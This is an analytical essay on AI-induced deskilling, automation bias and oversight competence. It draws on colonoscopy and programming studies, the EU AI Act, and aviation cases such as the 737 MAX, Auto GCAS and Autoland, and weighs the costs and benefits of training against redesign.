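*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. The software was on for some dates and off for others, so the same doctors still did some examinations unaided. The share of unaided examinations in which they detected an adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) in the three months before the introduction to 22.4% (145 of 648) in the three months after, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence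 interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

The study was retrospective and observational, and the patients changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which allowed the centres to take more people from their waiting lists. Examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, even though the researchers excluded the first 100 at each centre, when doctors were getting used to the software. People from the waiting lists may have had fewer adenomas. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower detection, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The fall in detection remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex (odds ratio 0.69, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89). They had no record of how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel,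 so they could not check whether doctors had begun to hurry.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, suggests seasonal variation as another possible explanation. The review found no other direct evidence that doctors perform worse without AI after getting used to it.

Lack of practice probably does not explain the whole fall. The doctors still did 47% of their later examinations without AI, and experts who practise that often should not lose a fifth of their detection rate within three months. Either the patients had fewer adenomas or the doctors were looking less carefully, perhaps because they had started to rely on the software's markings and kept the habit when the software was off. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved less during colonoscopy when they had AI help.

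This affects the choice of remedy. In a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend deliberate practice with the AI off, but the Polish doctors already had plenty of that. If their attention had slipped, they needed feedback on what they were missing more than they needed extra examinations without AI. The letter also proposes auditing performance with and without AI separately. This has better support, because a centre that looked only at its combined detection rate could not have told which examinations the fall came from.

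Van de Sande and colleagues also offer a more favourable interpretation, which they call skill reallocation. Doctors may practise spotting growths less because they are putting the effort into other tasks, such as exposing more of the bowel wall or judging which growths matter. Van de Sande and colleagues consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills needed when AI is absent or wrong. The Polish results give this interpretation mixed support. The doctors found about as many advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, as before. But their detection rate with AI was 25.3%, lower than the 28.4% they had achieved before AI was introduced, though the difference could be due to chance. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori described their study as hypothesis-generating and called for trials.

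A Norwegian trial has since found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
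|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after the AI was removed differed significantly from its rate before. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors runs from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about two, so a modest loss remains possible.

Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were switching between AI and unaided work when researchers measured them, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may disappear once people stop working with the software. Their measure also excludes growths smaller than 5 mm, so it could not detect a loss confined to the smallest ones. The software did not measurably help the experienced Norwegian doctors, who may have relied on it less.

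There is also no good evidence that AI stops new doctors from learning. The inexperienced Norwegians did no worse afterwards, although three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors trained with AI later scored better on quality measures than those trained conventionally, but the study included only six doctors.

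### Learning to program with an AI assistant

Programmers may depend more on AI while they are learning, because an assistant can do the whole task for them. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes for two tasks using Trio, a Python library that none of them had used before. Half had an AI assistant that could write complete solutions. Everyone then took a quiz without AI, which covered Trio's concepts, reading code and finding errors.

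On a 27-point scale, the AI group scored 4.15 points lower on average, with a rough 95% confidence interval from 1 to 7 points. They were not significantly faster, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes composing questions. The gap was largest in finding faults, which people need to do to check AI-written code. The unaided group ran into more errors and fixed them alone, and Shen and Tamkin think this is why they learned more.

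More than half of the participants had been coding for at least seven years, although Anthropic, the AI company whose fellowship programme supported the research, describes them as mostly junior. The unaided group scored higher at every level of experience.

Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings of the AI group and found six ways of using the assistant.

| How participants used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
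|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and solved errors alone | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Started with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Repeatedly asked it to fix or check code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

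Participants who tried to understand the work learned more, and they took only a few minutes longer than those who handed it all to the AI. An employer might therefore preserve much of the learning without banning AI. But participants chose their own approach, and those who asked good questions may have been better at learning anyway. The highest average also comes from only two people. To find out whether employers can teach these habits, researchers would have to assign participants to approaches at random and test them again weeks later.

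Records from a much larger group also suggest that the effect of AI depends on who uses it and how. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Stronger signs of AI-assisted practice were associated with slower skill growth among most users, but not among those who belonged to teams in elite contests. Among newer users who had reached an elite contest that bans AI, a larger shift towards such practice was associated with better results. The paper's explanation is that these contests select for people who use AI to supplement practice rather than replace it.

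Two people may produce equally good work with AI even if only one of them could do it alone. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that the data that companies collect on AI use mostly records how people use the skills they have, and seldom whether they are gaining new ones. To find out whether employees are gaining skills, an employer has to test them without the AI.

### Trained professionals given wrong advice

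Many employers teach staff how AI works and where it fails, hoping this will help them reject bad advice. In medicine, researchers have begun to study this with large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Trust or Verify?*, set out the protocol for a randomised trial of automation bias among physicians using ChatGPT-4o. The preprint on this question, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, compares physicians given erroneous recommendations with physicians given error-free ones. All of them had AI training and could choose whether to use the model.

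This design measures how much wrong advice lowers trained physicians' accuracy, but it cannot measure how much their training protected them, because it has no untrained group. For example, if trained physicians lost 10 percentage points, training prevented two-thirds of the loss if untrained physicians would have lost 30 points, but none of it if they would also have lost 10.

A second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, adds a change to the display. In it, 72 AI-trained physicians assessed six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. According to the trial's listing on Decentrialz, the nudge reminds physicians of the model's overall accuracy and adds a colour-coded confidence signal for each case. The trial tests what the nudge adds to training, so it also does not measure the value of the training itself. The colours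 could do harm if they signal high confidence in a wrong diagnosis.

Knowledge of the underlying task may offer more protection than knowledge of AI. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a simulation in which 20 radiology residents at two levels of training judged written breast-imaging cases. The more senior residents were much less prone to automation bias, with an odds ratio of 0.09. If junior residents followed wrong advice half the time, senior residents would follow it about 8% of the time. But the sample was small, and the researchers could not assign seniority. Parasuraman and Manzey also concluded from earlier research that experience does not make people immune to automation bias.

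Doctors may also sense that an answer is wrong without being able to correct it. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians who saw a biased answer from the model often kept their original diagnosis or changed to a worse one. Seeing the model's reasoning did not help. Yet they tended to rate these answers neutrally or negatively, so some may have had doubts. The size of the effect is very uncertain, as the confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 6 to more than 5,000. If the pattern is real, teaching these physicians to be more sceptical would have helped little unless they also knew more about rare blood diseases.

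Some evidence supports the other remedies. In their reply to the letters about the Polish study, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori cite behavioural research suggesting that nudges, or steps that make people think before accepting advice, might reduce overreliance. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent work suggesting that AI support helps doctors more when they also receive training in AI literacy. But such training could help doctors benefit more from good advice without helping them resist bad advice.

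A trial that isolated the effect of training would not need to be very large. If 40% of untrained professionals followed a piece of wrong advice and training cut that to 20%, researchers would need about 80 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

### What European law asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes human competence a legal requirement. As originally worded, Article 4 requires organisations that supply or use AI to take measures to ensure their staff have sufficient AI literacy. Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk systems, such as those used in some medical devices, so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to interpret and override the output and remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary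 competence, training and authority.

The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

As Gan and Gan point out, the Act does not specify how overseers should stay competent when AI does the routine work, or how to verify that they could manage if part of the system became unavailable. Unlike the US rules for reactor operators, Articles 14 and 26 set no minimum amount of practice and require no regular test. A hospital could therefore train its staff thoroughly once and have no evidence five years later that they could still find an adenoma without AI.

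Leaving the details open has an advantage, because no single number of training hours would suit systems as different as medical software and tools for screening job applicants, both of which the Act covers. Instead of setting hours, a regulator could require each organisation to state which errors its overseers must catch without AI, and to test those overseers regularly. This would set a minimum standard of performance and let organisations choose how to meet it.

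The emphasis on awareness has weaker support, because many students in the Berlin experiments followed wrong diagnoses despite a warning. Overseers may know about automation bias and still not notice when it affects them.

### Designing AI agents to preserve skill

Training also cannot help much if the system gives people no realistic chance to check it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) makes this argument about AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, such as editing files and running programs, with little human direction. The user of an agent is often also its overseer. Agents produce plans, actions and explanations faster than anyone can read them, and they repeatedly ask for permission to continue. Users get tired and start approving requests without reading them, and their skill at the underlying work decays.

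Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop, which they present as a risk but do not measure. If developers treat users' approval as a sign of success when they train the next version, hasty approvals will reward confident summaries that are easy to skim, which make careful checking even less likely. A decline in reviewers' skill would then make the AI worse as well as leaving its errors uncorrected. The formal models of training do not include this effect on the AI.

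They propose remedies for both developers and employers. Developers could have users record their own judgement before seeing the agent's recommendation, group related changes so that people can review them together, and make the agent stop before steps with serious consequences. Employers could schedule breaks, rotate staff and have them regularly do the task without AI. They could also plant known errors in the agent's output and give anyone who misses one a rest, a different task or retraining.

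Some of these design changes are a form of practice. A radiologist who writes down a diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer practises diagnosis and can compare the two answers each time. Singh and colleagues report that some institutions already require a minimum number of unaided cases before granting access to AI, and that Shell has early-career employees frame a problem before consulting AI. But if such practice added a minute to each of 40 cases a day, a reviewer would spend about 150 hours a year on it, so an employer might require it for only a sample of cases.

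Mitchell and colleagues argue that better explanations and activity logs would not solve the problem, because explanations can be wrong, can increase unjustified trust and require the same attention that users are losing. This is consistent with the haematology study, in which seeing the model's reasoning did not help. They are less persuasive about the size of the problem, because part of their evidence is users' own reports and a study of brain activity during essay writing, neither of which measures how well people check agents. They have not tested their remedies together, and they acknowledge early evidence that users dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance. Monitoring how long people spend on a review could also turn into workplace surveillance, and reviewers might learn to wait before clicking.

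### Silent errors and frequent updates

Aviation offers less guidance on silent errors because most of its training is for failures that pilots eventually notice. A Patriot missile crew deciding whether to accept the computer's identification of an aircraft is a closer comparison. Nothing prompts a reviewer to take over when an AI makes a silent error, so practice at taking over is useful only after something else has revealed the error.

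People also learn less from everyday practice when their errors go unnoticed. A pilot who flies an approach by hand can see at once how far the aircraft has strayed from the path, but a doctor who misses an adenoma may never find out, or may learn of it years later when the patient develops cancer. To learn from unaided work, people therefore need an independent check, such as a second reader or cases with known answers.

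A pilot may fly the same type of aircraft for years, but AI models change much faster. Qazi and colleagues planned their trial in 2025 around ChatGPT-4o, and the later nudge trial used ChatGPT-5.1. A new version may make different mistakes from the ones staff have learned to look for. Since the Berlin students learned to catch only the kind of failure they had practised, training based on an old version's mistakes may not help staff catch the new one's.

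Staff also need a long time to learn from experience how reliable a new version is. Suppose an update raises an AI's error rate from 1% to 2%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change, an organisation would have to check about 2,300 outputs from each version against the correct answers. A reviewer who can thoroughly check 20 a day would need more than five months for the new version alone, and the supplier may have replaced it by then. The organisation could detect the change sooner by sharing the checks among many reviewers or running both versions on a large set of cases with known answers.

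Skill at the task itself goes out of date much more slowly. An endoscopist who can recognise an adenoma, or a programmer who can find a fault in code, can use that ability with any version of the AI. This favours spending most recurrent training on that skill and giving staff a short briefing, with examples of newly discovered errors, whenever the model changes.

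## What training costs and what else the money could buy

An employer who knows which skills to train still has to decide whether training is the best use of the money. The case for spending it elsewhere is strong in aviation, where training is expensive and accidents are very rare. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Aviation Safety Whistleblower Report*, deaths per 100 million passengers in US commercial aviation fell by 95% in the 20 years before 2018. If training still prevents the same share of deaths, it now saves one-twentieth as many lives per passenger as it did before the decline.

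A repaired design also works on every flight, whoever is flying, whereas training must be repeated as pilots forget it and new pilots replace those who retire. Suppose, using invented figures, that a design fault would cause five accidents over a fleet's 25-year life. Training that prevents 30% of them costs $20 million a year, or $333 million per accident prevented. A redesign that prevents 95% costs $200 million once, or $42 million per accident prevented. After the redesign, continuing the training would cost about $6.7 billion for each further accident prevented.

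This comparison assumes that the fault is known and that the training has no other use. A simulator session that covers ten faults spreads its cost over all of them, and hand-flying skill also helps with undiscovered faults, as it did on Qantas flight 72. The argument is therefore strongest against drills for a single known fault that engineers can fix.

### The price of practice

When the FAA wrote its 2013 training rule, it estimated that renting an airline simulator cost an average of $500 an hour, plus the cost of an instructor. The table shows the estimated cost of a four-hour session shared by two pilots. All the figures except the FAA's simulator rate are invented.

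| Item | Calculation | Cost per pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | 4 hours at $500, shared by two pilots | $1,000 |
| Instructor | 6 hours at $100, including briefings, shared by two pilots | $300 |
| Pilot's time off duty | 6 hours at $150 | $900 |
| Travel and hotel | | $300 |
| Total | | $2,500 |

An airline with 5,000 pilots would spend $25 million a year to give each pilot two sessions. Taking a pilot off duty may cost the airline more than the pilot's wages if it has to cancel flights. In AOPA's *Training*, airline pilot Chip Wright describes how hard it is to get a twelfth of an airline's pilots into simulators every month while covering holidays and the normal schedule. Many airlines now train on a nine-month cycle instead of an annual one, so they have to release a ninth of their pilots each month, a third more than before.

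The cost of adding an exercise depends on whether it fits into an existing session. The FAA estimated that its new exercises would take 30 to 45 minutes of each recurrent course. At $500 an hour, 45 minutes of simulator time costs $375 per crew. Airlines objected that they book simulators in four-hour blocks, and an extra block would cost $2,000. The FAA replied that the airlines had five years to renegotiate their contracts.

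Flying by hand on ordinary flights needs no simulator, instructor or time off duty, but it may add some risk. Suppose 50 hand-flown approaches a year could replace $5,000 of simulator training for one pilot, a saving of $100 per approach. If an accident costs $500 million, one extra accident per 5 million hand-flown approaches would cancel the saving. An airline could not detect such a small increase in its own records. That uncertainty is a reason to choose good weather and quiet airports for practice, where the added risk is probably lowest, but it does not show that practice is unsafe.

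Pilots need simulators to practice emergencies, but they can practice routine hand-flying on ordinary flights. An airline that moved hand-flying practice to those flights could use the freed simulator time for emergencies without buying more hours.

### The FAA's estimate for its 2013 rule

The FAA estimated that the rule making upset training compulsory would cost the industry $274.1 million to $353.7 million and produce $689.2 million in benefits over the ten years from 2019 to 2028, according to World Airline News.

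The FAA also estimated a total cost of $323.1 million if simulators rented for $550 an hour and $332.4 million if they rented for $600. The extra $50 an hour adds $9.3 million, which implies about 186,000 simulator hours over the decade. At the standard rate of $500, the total would be about $314 million, of which simulator rent is only about 30%. The rest includes pay for pilots and instructors, classroom training and paperwork.

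To estimate the benefits, the FAA identified 11 accidents between 1988 and 2009 that the new training might have prevented or made less severe. Analysts scored how effective the training would have been in each case, and the agency assumed that similar accidents would continue at the same rate. The next table shows how the estimated benefit changes if some of the 11 accidents are left out. It treats them all as equally costly.

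| Accidents counted | Benefit over ten years | Benefit divided by the $314 million cost |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | $689 million | 2.2 |
| 8 | $501 million | 1.6 |
| 5 | $313 million | 1.0 |
| 4 | $251 million | 0.8 |
| 1 | $63 million | 0.2 |

The rule therefore breaks even at about five accidents. Southwest Airlines argued that at most four of the accidents used to support an earlier version of the proposal involved pilots' actions in flight, and that investigators had not named inadequate training as the probable cause of any of them. The FAA did a new analysis for the final rule, so Southwest's count does not apply directly to the 11 accidents. But if only four belonged in the estimate, the benefit would be less than the lowest cost estimate.

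Several airlines also objected that accidents had become rarer since 1988, partly because of terrain warnings and better navigation. If such improvements had already halved the risk, the benefit would fall to $345 million, just above the cost. The FAA tested the objection by using a more recent ten-year period of accidents instead of 22 years. The estimated benefit rose by 17%, although the airlines had expected it to fall. With so few accidents, one or two large ones can outweigh a general decline.

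One such crash was American Airlines flight 587, which killed 265 people in New York in 2001. The first officer reacted to turbulence from another aircraft by pushing the rudder pedals so hard that the tail fin broke off. The FAA cites the crash in support of more upset training, but the airline already had a programme for extreme manoeuvres. Investigators found that a simulator exercise in that programme could have given him an exaggerated idea of what such turbulence does. Estimates that assume better training will prevent accidents should also include the risk of accidents caused by bad training.

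Another way to judge the rule is by how many accidents it must prevent. Suppose preventing a death is worth $9 million, close to the official US figure at the time. Preventing a crash like Colgan Air's, which killed 50 people, would then be worth $450 million, not counting the aircraft. The rule would pay for itself if it had a 70% chance of preventing one such crash in ten years. That is plausible, but the accident records show that nobody could confirm it within a decade.

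Congress had ordered the FAA to require stall and upset training after the Colgan crash, so the agency could not have dropped it for being too expensive. The FAA refused to let captains at small airlines train every 12 months instead of every six, because that would reduce safety. It gave more weight to cost when it exempted cargo airlines from new rules on pilot fatigue. AVweb's *FAA Affirms Cargo Airlines Exempt From Safety Rule* reports that a pilots' union objected that cost was the only reason for the exemption.

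### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA's estimate compares costs and benefits for society as a whole, but a manufacturer compares its own. Boeing designed the 737 MAX so that pilots of the previous 737 could move to it without simulator training, which made the aircraft cheaper for airlines to adopt. AirInsight quotes a congressional finding that Boeing's December 2011 contract with Southwest required it to take at least $1 million off the price of each aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous 737. CBS News puts the possible cost to Boeing at up to $400 million on that contract alone.

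The MAX had larger engines, which changed how it handled when the wing met the air at a steep angle. Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when this happened. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle. In 2016, an engineer who had watched a pilot struggle in a simulator asked what would happen if MCAS activated repeatedly, and another employee questioned the use of a single sensor. According to CBS News, congressional investigators found that Boeing had dismissed such questions or had not investigated them thoroughly.

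Boeing also avoided describing MCAS as a new function, a description that could have led to closer scrutiny and a simulator requirement. With the FAA's approval, it removed references to MCAS from the pilots' manual, so pilots did not know about the system and could not practice handling its failure.

A failed sensor triggered MCAS on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed within minutes of take-off, killing 346 people in total. In *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed design flaws, faulty assumptions about how pilots would respond, and management failures at Boeing and the FAA.

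Boeing had counted on pilots to recognise the fault and counter it quickly. Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* reports that the company learned during development that pilots might not do so, but changed neither the design nor the training. According to Good Morning America, the NTSB found that both crews had faced multiple alarms at once. Designers who rely on pilots to take over quickly need to test this with pilots who are not expecting the fault.

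An FAA analysis estimated that the fleet could have more than 15 fatal crashes over about 45 years if nobody changed MCAS. The two actual crashes killed an average of 173 people, so 15 would kill about 2,600. At $9 million per death, the loss would be about $23 billion. Training that cost $400 million would be worth buying if it prevented 2% of those crashes. At ten times the cost, it would need to prevent 17%. Nobody knows whether training would have achieved that, but Boeing's saving was small compared with the harm at stake.

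Changing the software was still the better remedy, because it could stop a failed sensor from putting pilots in that position. Boeing reversed its position in January 2020 and recommended simulator training. When the FAA allowed the MAX to fly again that November, it required new software that compared two sensors and could activate only once in each event, and it required pilots to complete simulator training before flying the plane.

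### Who pays and who is harmed

Airlines pay for training through simulator rent and lost working time, and under the Southwest contract Boeing would have compensated the airline for some of that cost with a discount. Passengers and their families suffered most of the harm from the crashes, but *Boeing crashes were the "horrific culmination" of multiple mistakes, House report says* (Levin, 2020) puts Boeing's own losses in the billions of dollars. The company therefore had a financial reason to prevent the crashes, but those losses were uncertain and years away, while the discount was written into a contract.

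After the Lion Air crash, airlines also pressed Boeing to limit training. HeraldNet's *Lawmakers rip Boeing and FAA for roles in flawed Max* reports that Boeing gave in and proposed the lowest level of training on MCAS. On 1 March 2019, nine days before the Ethiopian Airlines crash, the FAA replied that this might not be enough.

*Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) described similar pressure two decades earlier. Training managers told Woods and Sarter that they had too little time to teach new cockpit systems, so pilots learned a few basic modes in training and the rest on ordinary flights. When teaching methods improved, airlines tended to shorten courses instead of raising the standard. Woods and Sarter argued that automation gives pilots more to know, and that the industry should "expand, not shrink" its investment in expertise.

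However, their argument is about complexity, and a system can become more reliable without becoming harder to understand. They also wanted designers to make automation show more clearly what it was doing and would do next. If designers succeeded, pilots might need less training.

The MAX also shows that when only significant changes to an aircraft lead to simulator training, a manufacturer gains by making a change look small. A regulator could weaken this incentive by requiring some simulator time for every new model, though this would waste money on models that really are similar to the old ones.

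### Automatic recovery in fighter aircraft

Engineers can sometimes automate the recovery. The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System pulls a fighter up when it is about to hit the ground. Pilots can fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground when they are disoriented, overloaded or unconscious. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, such crashes account for 75% of deaths in the F-16, and the system can prevent 98% of them.

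If these figures are right, training would prevent few additional deaths from flying into the ground once the system is installed. Out of every 100 F-16 deaths, 75 would come from such crashes. A training course that prevented half of those would save 37 or 38 lives without the system, but fewer than one with it. The 98% is the developer's own estimate, but even a system that prevented only 80% of these deaths would reduce the number of lives the course saves by four-fifths.

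Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft since late 2014, while the laboratory counts 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Before the Air Force installed it, DefenceTalk reported a projection that it would save 10 people, 14 aircraft and $530 million over the F-16's remaining life. By either count, it has already saved more people than projected. The $530 million comes to about $830,000 for each of the roughly 640 aircraft due to receive the system.

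Both counts come from organisations that developed the system, and some pilots might have pulled up in time without it. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes one who could not have, a trainee who lost consciousness under high acceleration and survived because the system acted. Training might help pilots avoid blacking out, but it cannot help them take over once they are unconscious.

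The task also suits automation. The signs of an imminent collision with the ground are clear, and pulling up is nearly always the right response. The recovery takes seconds and leaves the aircraft flying. According to Air Combat Command, the system should activate only when needed to prevent a collision, so it does not interfere with pilots flying low on purpose.

MCAS also moved the nose without a command from the pilot, but a false activation soon after take-off could push an airliner into the ground. A fighter that pulls up unnecessarily usually does little more than disrupt an exercise. Engineers therefore have to consider what an automatic recovery does when it activates by mistake, as well as how often it works when needed.

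### Emergency landing without a pilot

In a small aircraft with one pilot, there may be nobody else who can fly if the pilot collapses. Garmin's Autoland, introduced in 2019, can choose an airport, land there and stop the aircraft without passengers needing any flying skill. King Air Magazine reports that more than 1,700 aircraft now have it.

Garmin Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air landed near Denver, according to AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025). The cabin had lost pressure at 23,000 feet, but nobody was hurt. FLYING's *Garmin Autoland Passes First Real-World Test* explains that the system activated automatically and that the two pilots, both conscious, let it continue because conditions were complex.

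A single success is weak evidence of reliability, since even a system that failed half the time could easily succeed once. Test landings are better evidence, although they cannot cover every emergency. The flight also revealed a new problem, as automated messages described the pilots as incapacitated when they were not, according to AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision*. The ABC News report *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025) adds that the aircraft had lost contact with air traffic control, so controllers could not ask the pilots about their condition.

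The pilots still had to decide whether to switch the system off, which meant judging whether they were fit to fly, whether the automation was working properly and whether they could do better. Autoland removes the need for takeover skill when nobody on board can fly, but a conscious pilot needs judgement in place of some handling skill. Training for the decision to switch it off could be short, but it should include cases where the automation makes a mistake.

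Militaries face a similar choice when landing drones. The US Air Force long had pilots land its Predator drones by remote control, while the Army chose automatic landing for the closely related Gray Eagle. Comparing their accident rates would not isolate the effect of automatic landing, because the services also differ in their operators, airfields and missions. But a drone has nobody on board, so if the runway is clear of people, a commander can reasonably choose whichever method loses less money. The case for a performance floor is therefore much weaker for drone landings than for passenger flights.

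### When a safe stop creates another danger

Bainbridge recommended automatic shut-down wherever it was simple and cheap. An AI system that screens documents can often stop with no harm beyond a delay. Stopping a refinery is less simple because somebody has to start it again, and the Texas City refinery explosion happened during a start-up.

Suppose that an automatic shut-down system would prevent one serious accident every 100 years, but that each restart has a one in 1,000 chance of causing one. If the system shuts the plant down unnecessarily twice a year, the restarts cause an accident every 500 years, and the plant is still much safer with the system than without it. If it shuts the plant down unnecessarily ten times a year, the restarts cause as many accidents as the system prevents. The plant could spend money on reducing unnecessary shutdowns or on training operators in start-ups,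 and it should choose whichever prevents more accidents for the same money.

An aircraft cannot stop in flight, so an automatic system has to keep controlling it. The autopilot on Air France 447 could not do this once the airspeed readings became unreliable. Automatic recovery works best when it uses information that the original failure has not affected. Otherwise, the backup may fail along with the system it is meant to replace, and the pilot will have to take over.

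### Flying with fewer pilots

If automation were reliable enough to make takeover skill unnecessary, airlines could save far more by employing fewer pilots than by cutting training. EASA describes a proposal from manufacturers for one pilot to fly during long stretches of the cruise while the other sleeps, a first step that could eventually lead to flights with a single pilot throughout. The manufacturers argue that current automation, combined with new procedures and training, could make this possible.

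In 2025, EASA concluded that nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that such flights would be as safe as flights with two pilots on duty, given current cockpits and the limits of the research. Its five main concerns were detecting when a pilot is incapacitated, fatigue and drowsiness, grogginess after waking, the loss of cross-checks between pilots, and physiological needs such as using the toilet. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, considered the finding clear, according to FLYER. The association's members have jobs at stake, but the finding comes from a study by a research consortium led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre.

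The finding puts the burden of proof on those who want to remove a pilot, but it does not prove that reduced crews would be more dangerous. That burden is reasonable when the current arrangement has a good safety record, though it means the proposal can fail for lack of evidence even if it would be safe.

Most of the concerns are about the people in the cockpit and would remain even if the automation never failed. Suppose a pilot becomes incapacitated once in a million flight hours while the other pilot is asleep. The aircraft has to detect the problem and wake the other pilot, who then has to cope. If any of this fails once in 100 times, the aircraft will have no working pilot once in 100 million hours. To keep the resulting accidents to one in a billion hours, even an aircraft whose autopilot almost never disconnects would need an automatic landing system that saves it in nine out of ten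 of these cases.

AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops* lists the systems the agency wants before it reconsiders single-pilot operations, including pilot health monitoring, help with managing workload, and automatic safety backups. More training could not replace them all. Pilots can rehearse taking over after waking, but practice is unlikely to remove the grogginess. The captain of Air France 447, who had just returned from a rest break, did not recognise the stall.

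Even if new cockpits satisfied EASA, the remaining pilots might need more training, because a pilot alone at the controls would have to diagnose a fault without a colleague to cross-check the instruments. The airline could pay for this training with the money it saved by employing fewer pilots. If a pilot costs $200,000 a year to employ and $5,000 a year to train, removing one pilot would save enough to double spending on training for 40 others.
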